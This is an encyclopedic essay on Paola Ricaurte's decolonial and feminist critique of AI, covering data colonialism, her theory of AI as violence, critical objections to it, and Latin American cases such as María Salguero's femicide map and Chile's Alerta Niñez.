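# Paola Ricaurte's decolonial and feminist critiques of artificial intelligence

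## Paola Ricaurte's career and the decolonial ideas behind the work

Paola Ricaurte is a media scholar and activist who studies how digital technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), distribute power between countries and between groups of people. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society, she is a full professor at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico and a faculty associate at the centre. She argues that hegemonic AI, her term for the dominant AI that large companies and powerful states build and control, continues colonial, capitalist and patriarchal forms of power, and that communities can build other kinds of AI. Much of her vocabulary comes from Latin American social theory that predates the AI industry by decades.

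### From digital rights to AI

Ricaurte came to AI through teaching and activism. She holds two degrees in international journalism from the People's Friendship University of Russia and a doctorate in language science from Mexico's National School of Anthropology and History, according to Tecnológico de Monterrey. Around 2008 she began to study how young people used social media, and soon joined a digital rights collective. She told Meisenzahl and Chen (2019), in *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Paola Ricuarte Quijano*, that its members first supported parents who had lost children in a 2009 day-care fire. They then noticed how much the Mexican state was spending on surveillance equipment, and in 2013 they published a report on the software the government was using against journalists, human rights defenders and lawyers. Later they adapted Botometer, an Indiana University tool for identifying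 automated Twitter accounts, for Spanish speakers to use during election campaigns.

She also volunteered with Wikimedia groups and free software communities. In *What's Reflected Online Is Not a Mirror of Who We Are*, a profile in her university's science magazine, TecScience, she traces her outlook to the free software and open knowledge movements, and later to feminism. The Mexican state was one of her earliest targets, well before she wrote about Silicon Valley, which helps explain why her theory does not treat governments outside the West simply as victims.

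Ricaurte held a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2018–2019, where her project was to document women in Mexico and Brazil who taught other women about digital rights and digital security. She described their approach as micropolitics, because they wanted to change people and build networks of mutual support without waiting for a large reform of society. In *Paola Ricaurte-Quijano*, an interview with Carrijo and Escosteguy (2024), she recalled meeting the leaders of large technology companies and people who had built the early internet at Harvard, and seeing how centres of knowledge work in alliance with economic and political actors. With other visitors from outside the rich countries, she set up a working group on data, AI and the production of knowledge, and she dates the turn in her career to that group. Her recollection, given several years later, explains the direction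 of her research better than it supports any particular claim about AI.

Since then she has worked with civil society groups and served on expert committees of bodies such as UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum under the OECD. In 2025 TIME magazine put her on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, in the "Thinkers" category (Irais, 2025). The Berkman Klein Center (2025) attributed the recognition to her work on the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, a collective statement, and to her research and advocacy on how the AI industry exploits marginalised communities. In June 2026 she was the only Latin American among eight experts whom the Vatican's communication department had convened for a conference on AI and human dignity (González, 2026).

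### Coloniality, abroad and at home

Colonialism, in the narrow sense, is rule by a foreign power, and it ends when the territory becomes independent. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano coined the phrase "coloniality of power" for the hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge that colonial rule created and that outlast it.

In her 2023 talk *AI Ethics for the majority world*, Ricaurte used the language of science as an example, saying that a scientist who does not write in English "simply" does not exist. Mexico has been independent of Spain for two centuries, and no foreign government orders its researchers to publish in English, but journals, universities and the researchers themselves keep English dominant. That dominance cannot be a direct legacy of Spanish rule. It counts as coloniality only if the term covers a wider order in which Europe, and later North America, set the standard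 for valid knowledge, which is how Aníbal Quijano used it. But the size of American science since the Second World War would also explain why researchers write in English, and the example alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Quijano's scheme reaches well beyond knowledge. Alejandro Mayoral Baños summarises it in the opening chapter of the book by Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), *Resisting Data Colonialism*, under four linked domains of power:

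- authority, meaning the governments and armies that secured the colonisers' claims;
- the economy, meaning control of land, labour and natural resources;
- gender and sexuality;
- knowledge and subjectivity, where European ways of knowing displaced others.

Decolonial writers call these domains together a "colonial matrix" because each one supports the others. For instance, a belief in racial superiority justified both taking land and dismissing what the people on that land knew.

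If coloniality needs no foreign ruler, a country's own government can carry it on. The Mexican sociologist Pablo González Casanova used the term "internal colonialism" for the way national elites, after independence, go on dominating and exploiting peoples inside the borders, much as the colonial power had done. *Epistemologias de dados, colonialidade do poder e resistência*, the authorised Portuguese translation of a 2019 article by Ricaurte, applies the idea to data. The media scholars Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré had described "the South" as a metaphorical space of resistance and creativity. Ricaurte objected that governments, technocrats and academics in non-Western countries also adopt the dominant, data-centred way of knowing, and so colonise from within.

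On this account, a ministry that buys spyware takes part in colonial power, even if the seller is foreign. The same criticism applies to universities, and Ricaurte includes her own profession in it. She told Carrijo and Escosteguy that academics are privileged, despite precarious working conditions, and owe political work in return. Internal colonialism explains harms that follow the old colonial ranking, as when Indigenous communities lose control of their water, better than it explains the Mexican state's monitoring of journalists and lawyers. Those journalists and lawyers were not, as a group, people whom colonial rule had ranked lowest, and ordinary authoritarianism is enough to explain why a government would watch them.

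Ricaurte describes her framework as decolonial and feminist. The philosopher María Lugones, one of the main theorists of decolonial feminism, argued that European colonisers imposed a gender order together with a racial one. In Mayoral Baños's summary, colonial societies pushed women out of positions of power and treated them as a means of reproduction, and family and schooling then passed the arrangement on. Decolonial feminists conclude from this history that colonial and patriarchal power have to be undone together. They argue that a movement against colonial power keeps one of the colonisers' tools of rule if it leaves men's authority intact, and that women who already stand near the top of the colonial hierarchy are the main beneficiaries of a women's movement that ignores race and land.

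That is a stronger claim than saying the two reinforce each other, which Ricaurte credits feminist theorists of colour with showing. Women have won legal rights in many countries where racial hierarchies stayed in place, so some progress on one front alone is possible. Decolonial feminists would reply that these rights reached some women much sooner and more fully than others. Researchers can investigate whether this is true of a given reform, and the theory is most useful when it prompts them to do so.

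Her choice of the term "majority world" is part of the same effort to challenge inherited rankings. It refers to the countries where most people live, defining them by population rather than by position on a map. In the 2023 talk, Ricaurte said she used it "instead of the global South" and gave no explicit reason, but her examples suggest one. She pointed out that in English to "go south" means to decline, and that the familiar Mercator map makes Africa and Latin America look smaller than they are beside the countries of the north. The term had already appeared in the title of Ricaurte (2022), *Ethics for the majority world*. She has also used the older term since. In 2025, TIME quoted her as saying that the "Global South" provides land, labour and resources to the data industry, and that "nothing has changed in the international division of labor."

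### The data colonialism thesis

That remark comes close to the thesis of data colonialism, which two of her collaborators had already developed: Nick Couldry, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) argue that historical colonialism began with a seizure of land, resources and labour that later supplied much of what industrial capitalism ran on. Companies today, they argue, appropriate a new resource, human life itself, by converting it into data from which they profit. Couldry and Mejias consider this appropriation on a par with the first and think it may also prepare the way for a new form of capitalism. It would therefore be a new stage of colonialism and more than a leftover of the old.

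Couldry and Mejias mean this literally, and they distinguish it from the more modest thesis that companies such as Facebook benefit from inherited inequalities when they do business in Africa. Data colonialism can happen anywhere, including in rich countries, because people everywhere have lives to convert into data. Couldry and Mejias see two centres of it, the West and China.

The obvious objection to calling data extraction colonialism is that nobody conquers anyone to collect data. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord raised it in 2019 and proposed "data extractivism" as the more accurate name. Couldry and Mejias answer that colonial methods always varied, and that law and supposedly scientific data collection took over from physical force as colonial relations developed. The weakness in this answer is that they compare data extraction to the original landgrab, which was the violent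 part, while the methods they cite belong to a later phase. Their better reply is that data companies inherit two centuries of capitalist social relations, so they can take what they want without an army. Even so, a reader who thinks conquest is essential to colonialism will find the word too strong.

Scholars still disagree over the name. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) sort uses of the related term "digital colonialism" into three approaches and would keep the term only for the "continuist" one. They propose "data extractivism" for writers who use it as a metaphor and "digital coloniality" for those who take a "sequential" approach. Valente and Grohmann (2024), in *Critical data studies with Latin America*, want to look beyond the whole framework and draw on the region's longer tradition of social thought, including its work on dependence.

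Ricaurte's 2019 article appeared in the same journal issue as one of Couldry and Mejias's first statements of the thesis, and she cites them throughout. But while they start from the appropriation of data and ask what kind of economy it creates, she starts from Quijano and treats political economy as only a first step. Alongside the economy and politics, her model gives equal standing to knowledge, to being and feeling (gender, race, the body, language, emotion), and to nature. She argues that knowing, being and feeling can only be understood together. Couldry and Mejias had defined data relations as human relations that allow companies to extract data for profit. Ricaurte extends the thesis to include exchanges between objects, biological data, and data about water, energy and roads.

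Ricaurte's account differs from Couldry and Mejias's in where it starts and what it puts at the centre, but the two overlap. In their 2021 article, Couldry and Mejias describe her analysis as decolonial, intersectional and feminist, and they list it among the sources of the data colonialism thesis, alongside their own books and articles. Like Ricaurte, they draw on Quijano. They also say that any struggle over data must be a struggle over knowledge as well as over particular technologies.

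Densua Mumford, who studies international relations at Leiden University, thought this difference mattered. In a reply to the 2021 article, Mumford called the data colonialism thesis useful and convincing as an account of resource extraction, but questioned how decolonial it was and wondered why Couldry and Mejias had not called it data coloniality. Quijano's school traces coloniality to Europe's belief that it saw the world from a neutral, objective position and could speak for everyone. Mumford argued that Couldry and Mejias mention this belief but do not build their concept on it, so gender, race and sexuality come in late, as additions to an account of capitalism and colonialism. Mumford worried that a liberal could accept the whole thesis and respond with better privacy law, or a state could respond by claiming its citizens' data for itself, without either questioning whose knowledge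 counts.

Couldry and Mejias do reject the nationalist remedy, warning that technological sovereignty can be as much of a threat as data colonialism. But this warning comes in their conclusion and does not follow from their definition, so Mumford's criticism still holds. They cite Ricaurte in the passage Mumford judged closest to the decolonial core, which discusses the continuity of epistemic violence (the suppression of other people's ways of knowing). The objection applies less to her model because it includes knowledge and gender from the beginning. However, its many dimensions make it harder to prove wrong than a claim about who takes which resource.

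### Tierra Común

In 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the three scholars founded Tierra Común ("common land" in Spanish), a network of academics, practitioners and activists who want to decolonise data. Its best-known joint work is *Resisting Data Colonialism*, which the Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam published in 2023 as a free download. Acevedo and colleagues wrote and edited it over about a year of remote meetings. The group, 22 named people and a research group in Vancouver, describe themselves as members and allies of the network, so the author list is only a rough guide to who belongs. They include Couldry, Ricaurte, Joana Varón (who wrote the chapter on gender and sexuality) and Jes Ciacci of the Mexican digital rights organisation Sursiendo.

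After an introduction by Couldry, five chapters set out a framework covering the history of colonialism, racial capitalism, the role of science, the harms of data extraction and the erasure of other ways of living. Couldry opens with the data landgrab, while Varón writes about bodies and territories, so the book includes both starting points that separate Ricaurte from her co-founders. Nine "stories of resistance" follow, including accounts of opposition to mining in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, a campaign against a Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, surveillance in the Brazilian city of Recife, scams on Brazilian platforms, and a class in the American Midwest that looked for alternatives to automated number-plate readers. The last part contains an essay by Ricaurte on what lies ahead, a list of ten ways to resist data colonialism, and a lexicon.

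The book is meant as a practical tool for citizens, communities and teachers, and its stories are written from the viewpoint of the communities involved. It is therefore a good source on how people who resist a mine or a data centre understand what is happening to them, but a poor one on how common such resistance is or how often it succeeds, because the cases were chosen for being stories of resistance. Members can still add new stories to the online edition.

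## The theory: data as colonial power and AI as violence at scale

Ricaurte set out her own theory in three articles, one on data (2019) and two on AI (2022 and 2025). In all three she describes the power at work as violent, so the theory depends a good deal on what she means by "violent".

### Data as a way of knowing

Ricaurte applied internal colonialism to data in an article originally published in English as *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* (2019). An epistemology is a theory of what counts as knowledge, and she criticizes the belief that the best knowledge now comes from processing large amounts of data. She argues that people who hold this belief assume that data reflect reality, that data analysis produces the most valuable and accurate knowledge, and that the results can be used to make better decisions.

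Ricaurte questions these assumptions mainly for political reasons and does not refute them one at a time. She thinks this way of producing knowledge concentrates capital, extends surveillance and supports colonisation, which would be grounds for opposing it even if all three assumptions were true.

Her Mexican evidence counts against the first assumption. Mexico had a good international reputation for open government, yet its official records of killings and disappearances were incomplete. According to a national survey she cites, 93.6% of crimes in 2016 either went unreported or led to no investigation. A database of reported crimes therefore reflects what victims report and what officials choose to record. But a survey, which is also data, revealed this gap, and Ricaurte praises an activist who counted femicides that the state had missed. Her evidence gives reason to be cautious about official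 data, but it doesn't discredit measurement itself. She concedes this in her conclusion, where she asks how the dominant approach to data might help preserve lives, traditional cultures and environments.

Her model divides the coloniality of power into six dimensions, each with its own form of capture.

| Dimension | Form of capture | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Data capture | Data work, new industries and markets |
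| Politics | State capture | Alliances with technology companies, supranational laws |
| Knowledge | Algorithmic capture | Ownership of knowledge, categories for sorting people |
| Being and feeling | Capture of life | Psychological profiling, self-tracking, biological data |
| Nature | Capture of the commons | Land, water, air, biodiversity, energy |
| Sociotechnical systems | Technological capture | Software, hardware, AI, data centres |

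She then follows data through four stages: collection, storage and access, analysis, and use. In her examples, Facebook and the spyware maker NSO Group collect data, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud store it, and IBM and Palantir analyse it. The customers are governments, companies and universities. Under "use", she lists the ways predictive models reproduce structural violence (harm that comes from how a society is organised), from discrimination and manipulation to death.

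The stages are the most practical part of the model because they show where someone could intervene. For example, a government could act on collection by banning spyware, or on storage by building a public data centre.

Ricaurte also uses the model to criticise digital inclusion policies. In her view, "inclusion" usually means connecting people whose data is not yet being extracted, and digital literacy programmes in many cases recolonise Indigenous peoples. Yet she also writes that nobody has assessed how joining the digital economy affects marginalised groups. If so, she is judging these policies before anyone has assessed their effects, and a community that asked for an internet connection might judge them differently.

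Imanol Arrieta and colleagues argued in 2017 that people should be paid for their data, as did the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl in 2018. Ricaurte rejects this remedy. Following the philosopher Michael Sandel, she argues that it addresses unfair market conditions, when the problem is that public life is for sale at all. In her view, a formal labour relationship with the companies that hold people's data would complete the submission of human life to corporate interests. It would also impose one Western model on peoples who do not want the market to govern their lives, leaving less room for pluriversality, the view that many ways of knowing and living should coexist.

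She also writes that refusing to generate data now means exclusion. This strengthens the case, because people who cannot risk exclusion are in a poor position to bargain over the price. Her argument explains why payment would not end data colonialism, but it does not show that people would be worse off being paid for their data than supplying it for nothing, as they do now.

### Datafication, algorithmisation and automation

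By 2022 Ricaurte had turned from data to AI. In *Ethics for the majority world* she argues that hegemonic AI is increasingly capable of violence on a global scale, and that it works through three processes, which she calls epistemic because they concern knowledge. In her account, they sort people and places into global orders of classification, which lead to economic, social, cultural and environmental inequality.

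Ricaurte identifies dispossession as the harm of datafication, which turns life, bodies and territory into data. In the slides for her 2023 talk, she quotes a dictionary definition of "extract" that includes obtaining something from a person who is at first unwilling. This definition fits spyware well, but it fits a shop's loyalty card less well unless people have no real alternative to signing up.

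Through algorithmisation, algorithms come to mediate and govern social life, for example by selecting the news in a feed or scoring candidates to determine who gets an interview. The harm is that people can lose self-government even when each decision is accurate.

Automation then hands decisions to machines. Ricaurte associates it with violence, inequality and what she calls the displacement of responsibility, since an official can blame the system and the system's maker can blame the official. Her *Algorithmic assemblages of power* (Ricaurte Quijano, 2025) lists more concretely what the automation of society involves, including automated killing, wider surveillance, systems that define who counts as a threat, a new class of invisible and precarious workers, and the resource extraction that drives the climate crisis.

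Only some of these items are automation in the ordinary sense. A lithium mine automates nothing, but it belongs on the list because AI needs hardware. Ricaurte includes such things deliberately. In the 2023 talk, she said that one of her main concerns was the habit of discussing AI in terms of bias, because it limits attention to the software and leaves out the water, energy, minerals and labour that go into AI. Bias also doesn't cover all the problems with the software itself. Even if a facial recognition system were equally accurate for every face, the police could still use it to follow everyone at a protest.

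Ricaurte calls the whole arrangement a "bio-necro-technopolitical machine" or, in the talk, a "necrotechnopolitical tool". The compound echoes biopolitics, Michel Foucault's word for power that manages the life of populations, and necropolitics, Achille Mbembe's word for the power to decide who may live and who must die. Necrotechnopolitics is the way technical systems help determine whose lives are exposed to harm or death. Ricaurte wants the term to cover both targeting systems, which do this directly, and data centres that take water from dry regions, which might do it indirectly.

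The talk provides little evidence for the indirect deaths. Ricaurte said that the processes behind AI "are causing physical death of people", and then showed an image of opposition to a planned data centre in Chile. The slides list "death" as the last of ten costs, after items such as infrastructural inequality and weakened democracy, but give no example. Mining, pollution and war do kill people, but attributing a share of those deaths to AI would require tracing the minerals, water or weapons involved back to it.

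### Violence and harm at three scales

In the 2025 article, Ricaurte defines violence as "the capacity to produce harm as a result of power asymmetries", and harm as the effect of that violence on particular populations and territories. Each definition depends on the other, but she also uses a broader definition of violence that avoids this circularity. She takes it from the political scientist Daniel Mider, who finds violence wherever social structures produce political oppression, economic exploitation or a significant advantage for one group over another.

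Her description of violence as a capacity raises a further difficulty, because an actor can have a capacity without using it. Taken literally, it would make a company with the power to harm people violent before it did anything to them. She also quotes Mider's phrase "force in action", which implies that violence requires an act and fits her examples better.

Ricaurte then treats AI as a sociotechnical assemblage. She starts with the OECD's definition of an AI system, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and adds the people, institutions, resources, rules and labour that make the technology work. This broader view lets her look for harm at three scales.

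The macro scale is the world system, where she sees the United States and its largest companies setting the terms for everyone else. The meso scale covers countries and institutions. Governments in the majority world adopt AI to govern, local elites benefit, and US companies own most of the infrastructure. The micro scale covers the lives of individuals and communities. Here she distinguishes the hard power that states use in war, in prisons and at borders from the soft power of everyday AI, which can slowly change how people work, think and see themselves.

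Ricaurte opens the article with Walter Ferguson, a calypso singer from the Costa Rican fishing village of Cahuita, who died in 2023 at 103. In his song "Computer", Ferguson tells how the government gave him a pension and then took it away because, according to a computer, he had a lot of money and property.

She analyses the case at the micro scale and finds that Ferguson lost income, and with it the chance to improve his living conditions. He also suffered epistemic harm because, although he knew that the computer was wrong, the system was opaque and he had no way to make his knowledge count. Ricaurte considers it crucial that he was Black, the son of immigrants and a resident of a small coastal town. However, she does not compare him with other pensioners, so we cannot tell from his case whether a white pensioner in the capital would have fared better.

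The song is most revealing at the meso scale. Ferguson sings, "The officials they all agree", so people in the institution could have doubted the computer and did not. Ricaurte described this displacement of responsibility in 2022. Extending the story to the macro scale, as her theory suggests, would mean asking who sold Costa Rica the system and whose idea of efficient administration it served. She does not make that connection herself, and the lyrics she quotes do not identify the maker.

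They also do not establish that AI was involved. The song describes a computerised decision, but a clerk who checked the pension roll against a faulty property register could have produced the same result. A simple match between two files would not meet the OECD definition of AI. This hardly affects her point that a person can understand a system's mistake and still have no redress. But it makes the song weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the obvious remedy, a working appeals procedure, would have helped just as much against a mistake in a paper file.

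Ricaurte argues that the AI industry's talk of "responsible" and "trustworthy" AI goes only as far as its commercial interests allow. She prefers the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad's term "response-ability", the capacity to respond to others because our lives are bound up with theirs. In practice, she wants those responsible for a harm to identify it, acknowledge it publicly and quickly, explain how it happened and how far it went, and make reparation.

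Ricaurte recognises that when everyone shares responsibility, it can easily happen that nobody takes it. She therefore assigns responsibility according to power. Governments and industry bear the most because they have the greatest capacity to cause harm, and governments also have a duty to uphold human rights. In Ferguson's case, the pension agency would owe him a correction and back payment, whatever the supplier had done. But she gives no rule for dividing liability between an agency and its supplier, which a court would need if both were at fault.

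### Objections

Published criticism has mainly targeted Couldry and Mejias. Calzati (2021), in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, objects that they treat colonialism as if it had a fixed essence and overlook its material history, and reconsiders some of their main claims, particularly in relation to China. Milan and Treré (2024), in *Against decolonial reductionism*, warn more generally against invoking decolonial ideas without fully committing to practising them. Other scholars have taken up Ricaurte's own model. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo count her 2019 article among 51 academic texts centrally concerned with digital colonialism, and Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, builds on it. The objections below come from comparing Ricaurte's articles with one another and with later events, not from any of these writers.

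One problem with the 2025 definition of "violence" is its breadth. It would cover both a bank's loan model that rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group and an army's drone that selects and kills people without a human decision, since in each case a powerful institution harms people who have less power. Ricaurte's other distinctions do separate the two cases: physical or economic harm, hard or soft power, and sudden harm or harm that takes years. But she offers no measure of severity, which a regulator needs when deciding whether to ban a system or order repairs.

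The breadth also makes it easy to apply claims about weapons to everyday AI. In the same article, Ricaurte says AI is "a technology for extermination" if the powerful create, govern and use it. That is a defensible description of some weapons, but nothing in her account of everyday AI supports it.

Her best defence is that using separate words for different harms can hide their common source. One cloud company may serve both a bank and an army, and people can die from losing a welfare benefit as well as from a missile. The peace researcher Johan Galtung made a similar case for the idea of structural violence in 1969, but he distinguished it from violence that one person does to another. Ricaurte could adopt his distinction without weakening her argument.

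A more serious problem is her conclusion that the harm done by hegemonic AI is "inherent". She reasons that AI began among a white, patriarchal elite in American research institutions, that the technology embodies its makers' values, and that it is therefore harmful by nature. But a technology's origins are a poor guide to its effects. The free software movement, to which Ricaurte traces her own outlook, was started by a programmer from the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She also relies on Langdon Winner's claim that artefacts have politics, but Winner distinguished technologies that favour one group because of how they were designed from technologies that require a particular political order. Her history of AI is evidence of design choices, which other designers could make differently.

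Ricaurte has helped to make part of this case. In *Toward a popular theory of algorithms*, Siles, Gómez-Cruz and Ricaurte (2023) argue against the assumption that algorithms have the same effects everywhere. They criticise Couldry and Mejias, among others, for inferring similar effects from the use of the same procedures in different places. Their alternative draws on a Latin American tradition of studying *lo popular*, marginalised people's everyday experience with the media. They propose studying playful cultural practices, imagination, resistance and "in-betweenness", meaning that people can obey and resist an algorithm at the same time.

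Their example is an earlier study of Spotify users in Costa Rica. According to Siles and colleagues, users expected Spotify's recommendations to respect local rules of social behaviour and rejected those that did not. The same people welcomed the platform as a way to join global conversations about music and technology. If effects vary this much with the user, they seem unlikely to follow from the makers' values alone.

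The two positions are compatible if "inherent" is applied more narrowly. Harms that arise from producing AI, such as the taking of data, low-paid labour and the use of water, come with the way companies now build it, and users can do little about them. Spotify, for example, went on extracting and exploiting its users' data however they responded to its recommendations. Harms that arise from using AI depend on the place, the institution and the people. Even the production harms owe more to costs and regulation than to anyone's values, since a well-meaning company under the same competitive pressure would be tempted to buy the same cheap labour. Ricaurte often writes of AI "in its current form", which fits her evidence better than "inherent".

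Her emphasis on US dominance has aged less well. The 2025 article treats China's commercial and innovation strategies as too limited to change the balance of power. Since then, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, have spread even in the United States. A ministry in Peru or Kenya that wants a capable model no longer has to rent one from a US company.

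A defender of the 2025 article could answer that models are only one layer. The United States still has leverage over chips because its export controls limit China's access to Nvidia's most advanced processors. That supports a claim of American dominance in hardware, which is narrower than Ricaurte's claim.

Her 2019 model accounts for the change better than the diagnosis in her 2025 article, which names no Chinese company. In 2019 she wrote that although her examples were Western companies, researchers could use the same model to map Chinese companies and their rivalries or alliances with the West over markets in Africa and Latin America. She added that this work needed a more detailed map of data flows, infrastructure, industries and markets. A country that replaced an American AI model with a Chinese one might still depend on foreign hardware and send its data abroad, and the four stages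 of Ricaurte's model would show where.

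## The evidence from Latin American cases, interviews and monitoring

### The map of femicides in Mexico

Ricaurte's 2019 model of data colonialism begins with data collection, but the case study in the same article concerns data that the Mexican state failed to collect. In January 2016, María Salguero, a geophysicist and activist, began to map femicides, the killings of women because of their gender. IQ Latino's *One only woman is mapping the femicides of all of Mexico* describes how she set up Google alerts for phrases such as "woman stabbed" and "girl murdered", checked them every morning along with the crime pages of newspapers from across the country, and added the cases to an online map.

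Ricaurte values the detail of the map as much as its total. Salguero's categories include the victim's age group, her relationship to the killer, how she died, the crime scene and her migration status. Another category covers killings of trans women. Salguero classified the cases according to a United Nations protocol for investigating such killings in Latin America. By January 2018 she had recorded more than 3,800 cases, compared with 1,500 in official figures.

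Ricaurte acknowledges that the map misses deaths the press did not report. She doesn't say which period the official figure covers, though, and her comparison can't show whether the gap exists because the authorities didn't know about some deaths or because they recorded them as something other than femicide.

The second cause is a large one. Mexican law calls the crime *feminicidio*, a word the anthropologist Marcela Lagarde introduced to stress the state's complicity. *¡No Fue Suicidio, Fue Feminicidio!* (Soria-Cruz, 2025) explains that the federal code has listed seven circumstances since 2012, among them sexual assault, earlier threats and a relationship of trust between killer and victim. Any one of them should be enough for prosecutors to open a feminicide investigation, but often it isn't. In 2020 the federal government reported 3,723 killings of women, and prosecutors investigated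 only 940 of them as feminicides. The other 2,783 were in the official records under different headings. A map compiled from newspapers could therefore show far more femicides than the official count even if the state had recorded every death on it.

The way killings are classified also lets officials report progress. In the state of Michoacán, one federal agency counted 145 violent killings of women in 2024 and another counted 167, but the authorities classified only 14 as feminicides. That July, the head of the national commission on violence against women praised the state government because feminicides from January to May had fallen from 11 to 8. With numbers this small, prosecutors could produce such a fall by classifying three cases differently.

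Some deaths do seem to be missing altogether, or at least from one register. Saide Mobayed Vega and Maria Gargiulo compared the national statistics institute's mortality records with the security ministry's investigation files and found that they disagree because of underreporting, according to Femicide Watch's *Querying feminicide data in Mexico*. Soria-Cruz points out that independent counts are also hard to compare because their variables differ greatly. To learn how many women the state had overlooked, someone would have to match Salguero's cases with the death register one by one.

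Ricaurte writes that the lack of data on femicides, whose victims are often young women with low incomes, reinforced structural violence in Mexico. She calls the country's open-data policies a mask that drew attention away from such omissions. Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism is built around extraction. It does not describe this case, because the harm came from missing data and no company profited from these women's data. Coloniality of power fits better because it includes the power to decide what counts as knowledge.

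Ricaurte can call a state colonial for recording too much about people, as with spyware, and also for recording too little, so she needs a way to tell good records from bad ones. Salguero's work suggests asking who controls the data and who benefits from it. The choice of tools is a less reliable guide. Ricaurte praises the project's explicit decision to use free software, but the map drew on alerts from Google. The map is also an exception to her 2022 argument that datafication means dispossession, because Salguero turned deaths into data to demand justice for the dead.

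The evidence that the map changed anything is modest. Ricaurte mentions press coverage, museum exhibitions and a public reaction. Soria-Cruz says activists' counts in general have given the women's movement authority and resources, but she doubts that more numbers will help much now. In her view, Mexico had too little data about the women killed in Ciudad Juárez in the 1990s and now has too much about the whole country. She also notes that activists reject official data while relying on it. The movement's best-known figure, ten women killed every day, comes from the government's total for all killings of women. Official feminicide investigations in 2020 numbered fewer than three a day.

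The map also depended heavily on Salguero, who maintained it with her own money and in her spare time while working for the National Search Commission, which looks for missing people. She called it "a map of pain". It held 6,583 cases by January 2019 and, according to Femicide Watch's *María Salguero* (2021), nearly 10,000 by mid-2021. Such counts are still needed. Global Voices' *From Ciudad Juárez to Latin America* (2026) reports that governments recorded at least 4,855 femicides in Latin America for 2024, and that civil society groups that monitor the press often arrive at higher figures. AymurAI, a feminist AI project for court records, responds to a similar shortage of data in the justice system.

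### Algorithmic government in Brazil and Chile

The Mexican state recorded too little about murdered women, while other governments in the region were feeding the records they had into automated systems. Ricaurte analyses this trend with the concept of algorithmic governmentality, which the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the political philosopher Thomas Berns developed. It means governing people by processing large amounts of data about them. A law that forbids an act applies to people who have committed it, but an algorithmic system can assign people to a risk group and treat them accordingly before they have done anything. Nobody has to debate or publish a rule first. Rouvroy worries that such systems begin to replace politics, law and social norms.

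In a 2024 commentary, *Algorithmic governmentality in Latin America*, Ricaurte, Gómez Cruz and Siles González apply the concept to a region of high inequality, corruption and impunity. They argue that governments there, whatever their ideology, have used talk of innovation to justify automating public administration. They see algorithmic governmentality in shared visions of what technology will do for society, in the US government's soft power over the region, and in governments' automation of social control and existing inequalities.

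In *Ruling with Algorithms?*, a TecScience summary of the commentary, Ricaurte Quijano gives two examples. Brazil's Ministry of Economy worked with Microsoft to improve job matching in the National Employment System (SINE). Chile's Alerta Niñez ("Childhood Alert") was a pilot project to predict which children and adolescents were at risk of having their rights violated. For both, she draws on case studies published in 2021 by Derechos Digitales, a Chilean digital rights organisation. Bruno, Cardoso and Faltay wrote the one on Brazil, and Valderrama wrote the one on Chile.

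Her account contains two kinds of statement, some about how governments set the systems up and others about what might follow.

| System | Reported features | Feared results |
|---|---|---|
| SINE | Microsoft may process jobseekers' data without their direct approval; no comprehensive audit for bias; no citizen involvement in the design | Discrimination between jobseekers; errors that nobody detects in time |
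| Alerta Niñez | A consent form that does not make clear that the system predicts risk; an audit announced without criteria or a named auditor | Risk scores too high for disadvantaged children and too low for privileged ones |

Neither case includes a documented harm, such as a jobseeker who lost an opportunity or a family that officials wrongly investigated. The reported features still deserve criticism, because a government that doesn't audit a system can't know whether it discriminates, and that is a failure whatever an audit would have found. But these features show negligence, which is less serious than the "violence" Ricaurte's theory describes.

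SINE's lack of an audit is probably a more serious fault than its lack of consent. Brazilian law normally requires consent but makes an exception for public policy, and an unemployed person who needs the service is hardly free to refuse. An audit would protect that person better. Auditors could submit pairs of applications that differed only in sex, race or neighbourhood, and compare the vacancies offered. Brazilian law also provides for compensation when an automated system causes harm. But while Walter Ferguson, the Costa Rican singer who lost his pension, knew that the computer was wrong, jobseekers cannot complain about vacancies they were never shown.

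The fear in Chile stems from a well-understood statistical problem. Alerta Niñez relied on administrative data, which mostly describe people who already have contact with public programmes. A family that uses public clinics and receives benefits appears in many more records than a family with a private doctor and a private school. Officials are also more likely to discover mistreatment in the first family because more of them see the children.

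As an invented example, suppose that 10 in every 100 children suffer a violation of their rights, whether or not their families use public services. The authorities discover 8 of the 10 cases among families that use the services and 2 of the 10 among families that do not. A model trained on these records would estimate the risk at 8% for the first group and 2% for the second. It would rate poor children as four times as likely to come to harm when the real risk was the same, and it would look accurate if its makers tested it against more records of the same kind. If officials then visited the high-scoring families more often, they would discover more cases there, and the next version of the model would be trained on those.

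In this example both scores are too low, and the error that matters is the difference between them. Ricaurte expects the model to err in both directions. Mistreated children in wealthier homes lose out if officials respond to a high score with help, while poor families suffer if officials respond with an investigation. However, a higher average score for poor children does not prove bias, because poverty can put children at risk. To distinguish bias from real risk, researchers would need a measure that does not depend on contact with the state, such as a confidential survey of young people from every social class.

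In both the Mexican and Chilean cases, official records depend on what officials notice and how they classify it. In Mexico, prosecutors leave many murdered women out of the feminicide figures, and in Chile, a predictive system may too readily classify poor children as at risk. Of Ricaurte's claims about data, the Latin American evidence best supports this one, which holds whether or not one calls the problem colonial.

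The two systems offer less support for the idea of US soft power. Microsoft's role in SINE shows that a Brazilian ministry depended on an American company, but Ricaurte describes no action by the US government, and she mentions no foreign supplier in the Chilean case. Showing soft power would require evidence of how the ministry chose its supplier, including any diplomatic pressure or trade terms. Contracts and procurement files would be the obvious source, but Ricaurte complains that governments keep procurement opaque and warns that the secrecy can hide corruption.

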